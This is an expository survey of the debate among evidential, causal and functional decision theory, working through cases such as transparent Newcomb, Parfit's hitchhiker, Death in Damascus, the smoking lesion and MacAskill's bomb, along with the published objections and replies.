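Defenders of EDT have some replies. Arif Ahmed reserves the ostrich comparison for theories that recommend tampering with your beliefs directly, say by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this but say that paying is foolish whatever one calls it. They also concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict, though they distrust such requirements because they sometimes rule out every available act. An agent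 following policy-choosing EDT would also keep the dollar, because John's risk before the first flash is 50% under either policy.

### Visible boxes and a ride out of the desert

In a variant of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The second box contains $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor expected the agent to leave behind the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both boxes full. Once an evidential agent sees both boxes full, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents. She values the second box alone at $1,000,000 and both at $1,001,000, so she takes both. Arbital's introduction for philosophers adds that watching herself do this would lead her to conclude that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, rather than to doubt that the box was full.

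A good predictor rarely makes that one. At 99% accuracy, an evidential agent finds the second box full only 1% of the time:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If she wore a blindfold, she would face the ordinary problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. So before looking, she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, assuming the predictor foresees it too.

Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming. Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, because she can always ignore it, but the evidential agent knows that she won't. Isaacs and Levinstein are more lenient about a similar case with a $1 fee. Their agent pays to stop her later self from making a choice that she already considers bad, whereas John has no later decision to protect.

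Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in exchange for a promise to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once safely in the city, an evidential agent doesn't pay, because paying would only be bad news. The agent can foresee this in the desert and so can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves the agent there. Agents who would pay lose the equivalent of $10,990 on average, and agents who wouldn't lose $990,000.

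Neither case favours CDT, because causal agents also take both visible boxes and refuse to pay the driver. Many philosophers don't regard either choice as a failure. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it "standard lore" that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. William MacAskill has defended Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you are certain what each option will give you, you should take the one that gives you most. Leaving $1,000 in a box you can see into violates it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that comparing average winnings proves much, since for almost any two theories there are cases where one beats the other. He describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

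People's intuitions aren't much help. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both visible boxes, even though the problems are equivalent. They suspect that people choose differently because they feel morally obliged to repay someone who saved their life. Carlsmith wonders whether much is left to argue about, because everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays and that you should commit to paying if you can. The remaining dispute may be over whether to call the payment itself "rational".

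Policy-choosing EDT pays the driver and leaves the $1,000 in the visible box. The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the idea about simulations here too, arguing that an agent who might be inside the predictor's simulation has a reason to take only one box even when she sees that both are full.

### Cosmic rays

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a case against EDT that involves no predictor. An agent who follows EDT can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then show that a ray had hit her and leave her $900 worse off, so she takes the $1.

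This case is more worrying than an ordinary mistake because her belief about herself turns out to be true. She takes the $1 every time except when a ray hits her, and then she loses $900, so nothing in her experience would correct her. A causal agent takes the $100 whatever she expects herself to do.

The example does depend on a very odd starting belief. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, EDT recommends the $1 only to an agent who thinks the chance that she would choose the $100 without a ray's interference is below about nine in a million. If she thinks it is higher, taking the $100 is too weak as evidence of a ray to deter her, and she takes it. An agent who expects to take the $100 will therefore take it, as she expected. It is hard to see how a sensible person would become 99.999% sure that she was about to turn down $99 for no reason, and Carlsmith treats the case as a problem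 for a "naïve formulation" of EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a theory of rational choice should give good advice even to someone who expects to choose badly. That seems fair, though an evidentialist might borrow Ahmed's reply to van Fraassen's gene example and say that the agent really chooses which bill to try to take. If the ray strikes after she has made up her mind, trying to take the $100 is no evidence of a ray, and EDT recommends trying. The reply fails if the ray changes which bill she tries to take.

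## How the failures lead to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares trace these failures to how an agent following EDT imagines her options. To imagine taking the $100 bill, she conditions on taking it, which also makes her imagine everything she associates with that act, including the cosmic ray. She can't imagine taking the bill without the ray. They argue that EDT keeps too many of the correlations between an act and the rest of the world, while CDT keeps too few.

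The complaint about CDT is clearest when Newcomb's predictor never makes mistakes. A causal agent who has left with $1,000 thinks she would have got nothing if she had taken only one box. She imagines acting differently but assumes the box would still be empty, so she is imagining that an infallible predictor predicted her choice incorrectly.

This habit can hurt her much more in Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper based on an old story. Death has perfectly predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. She should stay and save the $1,000. But a causal agent who expects to stay thinks Aleppo would be safer, and once she expects to flee, she thinks Damascus would be. If somebody then offers her, for $1, a coin so random that even Death can't predict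 it, she declines, even though tossing it to choose a city would give her a 50% chance of living. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she thinks one of the cities already offers her at least even odds. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal theorists don't accept that CDT gets such cases wrong.

### Two calculators

To explain which correlations an agent should keep, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other also shows 7336 because both displays depend on the same sum, although neither calculator affects the other and they may differ in design. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it holds whenever two physical systems compute the same function. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen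 to be pink, that is only a correlation, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

Newcomb's predictor is like the second calculator because she works out where the agent's reasoning will lead, whether with a mental model, notes or a simulation. Errors in her model make her prediction depend less on that reasoning, but they don't remove the dependence. The lesion is like the pink casing because it causes cancer through a process that doesn't involve predicting anyone's decision.

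FDT tells an agent to suppose that her decision procedure has a certain output, and to change whatever depends on that output and nothing else. Writing *x* for what she has observed, the three formulas are:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a, x)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(a), x)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In the last formula, P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for a graph of dependencies, including dependencies on the results of computations. A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of the function she is running. In Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from that output to both her act and the prediction.

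The observation *x* also plays a different role. EDT and CDT agents treat what they see as evidence about the world. For an FDT agent, it is an input to the function, and she asks what the function should return for that input. She can therefore take account of situations in which she would never have seen *x*. (In the guide's version of the formula, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer that version too, but think it matters only in some problems with several agents.)

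This matters most when Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose an FDT agent would take both boxes if she saw that the second was empty, but she sees that both are full. If her function returns "one box" when she sees that both are full, she gets the million 99% of the time and $1,000 otherwise, for an average of $990,010. If it returns "both boxes", she averages $11,000. So she takes only the second box and leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million.

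### Binding oneself in advance

On the guide's toxoplasmosis page, Yudkowsky gives a reason to distinguish predictors from lesions other than that it yields the answers he and Soares want. He asks what followers of the other theories would commit themselves to beforehand, a test that doesn't assume FDT. Before the predictor examines them, both evidential and causal agents would bind themselves to take one box, since this raises their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000.

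Both would also bind themselves to pet the kitten. With the earlier figures and 15% of subjects infected, a commitment to pet is worth −1,499,000 and a commitment to go home is worth −1,500,000. Petting is no longer bad news for the evidential agent, because she does it to keep her commitment. So each theory treats the two problems alike at the moment of choice but differently in advance, which suggests that the problems differ in structure.

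The test works for the evidential agent only if wanting the commitment isn't itself a sign of infection. If cat-lovers were keener to sign up, wanting the commitment would be a sign of infection, unless she already knew how much she likes cats. The test therefore needs the same self-knowledge as the tickle defence.

A causal theorist can also accept the result without accepting FDT. Committing early causes a favourable prediction, but no commitment can affect whether someone is infected. Once the predictor has left, it is also too late to affect the prediction. To reach FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to do it without being bound. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, reject this premise and accept that a rational agent's preferences can conflict over time.

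In Arbital's introduction for computer scientists, Yudkowsky argues that both EDT and CDT agents would rewrite their own source code if they could, because they foresee choices they don't want their later selves to make. An evidential agent in the desert, for example, wants her later self to pay the driver. An LDT agent has no such reason to rewrite its code, so Yudkowsky recommends that research on self-modifying agents start from LDT.

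But a causal agent who rewrites herself doesn't end up with LDT. In Arbital's introduction for philosophers, Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent who gains the ability to rewrite herself at 7am. She makes herself take one box if the predictor scans her brain at 8am, but two boxes if the predictor scanned it at 6am and foresaw the rewriting, because she believes her new code can influence only the later scan. Logical decision theorists call the result "Son-of-CDT". The argument counts against CDT as a stable design, but it doesn't show that every agent would converge on LDT.

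### The lesion worked through

Yudkowsky and Soares show in detail how FDT handles the smoking lesion. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and one without it values smoking at −$1. Because an agent's decision function uses her values, these two agents have different functions. The lesion determines which function controls an agent's body, but she doesn't know which one she is running.

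Suppose she does have the lesion but puts the chance of that at *p*. Her chance of survival is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it, so survival is worth $10,000 or $990,000 to her on average. Let *q* be the chance she gives to smoking if the other function is in control. Intervening on the smoke-lover's function gives:

EU(smoke) = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

EU(refrain) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

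The chance of having the lesion is *p* in both lines, because the lesion doesn't depend on what the function returns. Smoking is therefore worth *p* × $1,000 more than not smoking. The gain is multiplied by *p* because her choice of output matters only if this function controls her body. At *p* = 10%, smoking is worth an extra $100, so she smokes.

The calculation requires an agent who doesn't know her own values, which is awkward for FDT. On the toxoplasmosis page, Yudkowsky points out that the FDT formula refers to the agent's whole algorithm, including her utility function. An ideal FDT agent should therefore already know how much she likes kittens and learn nothing from petting one. He says nobody has yet worked out a version of LDT for agents who are uncertain about themselves, and that adding something like ratification might cause infinite loops.

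The introduction for philosophers has a workaround. A reliable informant tells the agent that, by coincidence, the infection rate in this sample is 20% among the types of agent who pet the cat and 10% among the other types. She reasons that if people like her refrained, the informant would have given her different statistics but she would be no healthier, so she pets the cat.

An evidential agent who knew her own utility function as well as FDT assumes would have the tickle defence in the ordinary version of the dilemma, and would also pet the kitten. EDT and FDT disagree there only if the evidential agent lacks self-knowledge that FDT takes for granted. The table gives EDT's verdicts without that defence:

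| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Toxoplasmosis | Go home | Pet the kitten | Pet the kitten |
| Termite dilemma | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Visible box, seen full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction varies with the function's output. In the termite dilemma, it recommends refusing to pay because a function that returned "pay" would bring more letters without getting rid of any termites.

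### Supposing the impossible

FDT gives these answers only if someone supplies the graph. Logic fixes a function's output, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible, like 6288 and 1048 adding up to 3159. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a general method for finding the arrows FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

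Schwarz thinks FDT's need to reason from false mathematical suppositions may be fatal to it. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive a contradiction. If an FDT agent reasons this way, anything follows from the false supposition that her function returns "two boxes", including that the opaque box is full. Schwarz also asks whether FDT's outputs in other problems would stay the same if its output in one problem were different.

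Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output. But a mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is false, whereas their FDT agent is almost certain, before she considers taking two boxes, that she will take one.

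Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this" instead, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different function. They object that she would also have to imagine predictors responding as if her real function had changed, which brings back the original difficulty. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), a conference paper, and *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online proposal, continue work on this difficulty.

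### Who does better?

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. A later paper on the theory, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a position again. FDT tells you to refuse, because such blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz calls this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed.

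*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example. EDT and CDT recommend paying $100 for the right box, while FDT recommends taking the left box, despite the bomb.

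FDT recommends taking the left box because people who would take it almost never find a bomb in it. Judged before the prediction, this policy saves $100 at a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, which is worthwhile for anyone who values her life at less than $10²⁶. A reader of Schwarz's essay defends FDT in a similar way, arguing that the situations where it does worse are impossible with a perfect predictor and rare with a very good one. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks it is fairer to test a theory by how well it does in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it.

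The dispute is partly about how to judge a decision theory's performance. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, roughly one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves. They admit they can't define fairness precisely. Schwarz objects that an evidential theorist would measure this dependence by correlation, and a causal theorist would deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the result also depends on a box the agent can't affect. Sjölander complains more generally that authors often say one decision theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

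A commenter on the LessWrong post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* asks why an agent in these comparisons may decide to follow FDT but may not bind herself in some other way. If a causal agent could make herself keep promises by an act of will, she would get her ride out of the desert too. Another forum post, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that the two sides have reached an impasse over intuitions, and that it would help to read theories like FDT as theories about commitment. This reading would make FDT's advice about the bomb easier to understand, but would also concede much of what Schwarz says about the choice itself.

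### Predictors who don't run your algorithm

MacAskill's other main objection is that FDT doesn't reliably recommend one-boxing. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like your algorithm, so FDT seems to count her forecast as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Abram Demski suggested to him that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill answers that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts.

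He adds that no sharp line separates a lesion from a predictor. If a lesion causes both one-boxing and a full box, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If somebody looks at the lesion, predicts one-boxing and fills the box, FDT presumably recommends taking only one. A tiny change in the mechanism somewhere between these cases must reverse the advice.

MacAskill also denies that there is always a fact about which algorithm something is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and leaves it out wherever ours shows one. The calculator computes the same sums as ours if the minus sign has the opposite meaning in that country, and different sums if it has the same meaning. One could reply that Newcomb's predictor settles what her model's output means by how she uses it, since she fills the box when the model returns the symbol she reads as "one box".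 This reply helps less when nobody is reading the output.

The most recent academic treatment found, Neal's paper of August 2026, defends CDT but makes a similar distinction between predictors. Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is a realistic one that exploits statistical patterns. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. CDT itself then recommends taking one box, because the simulation's choice to do so causes the predictor to fill the real box. If she cares what the real participant wins, even a 0.2% chance of being the simulation is enough, since one-boxing then has an expected gain of about $2,000 and an expected cost of less than $1,000.

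Neal therefore reaches FDT's answer for both kinds of predictor without supposing anything impossible. His view and FDT give different answers when no one is being simulated. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Neal recommends betrayal, whereas FDT recommends cooperating with an exact psychological twin, because both twins' choices are outputs of the same function.

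### An evidential theory that chooses policies

Demski's policy-choosing version of EDT, combined with the tickle defence, gives the same verdict as FDT in every row of the table, so the strongest cases against ordinary EDT are not reasons to prefer FDT to this version. It also has the same problem as FDT in the bomb case, because it too would choose the left box before seeing the boxes.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on the proposition that her function has a certain output instead of intervening on it. They set it aside because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false statement of logic. But their own version has a similar problem, which they handle by assuming that the agent already has the right graph. An evidential theorist could likewise assume that the agent has the right conditional probabilities.

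Policy-choosing EDT and FDT still disagree most clearly about Demski's robots, who don't know whether they love smoking. Policy-choosing EDT still recommends that the smoke-lovers refrain. By the reasoning Yudkowsky and Soares use for the lesion, FDT recommends that they smoke, because the hunter's choice of targets doesn't depend on what the robots' decision function returns. FDT's answer is more sensible here, but only for agents who don't know what they want, and Yudkowsky concedes that LDT has no worked-out account of such agents.
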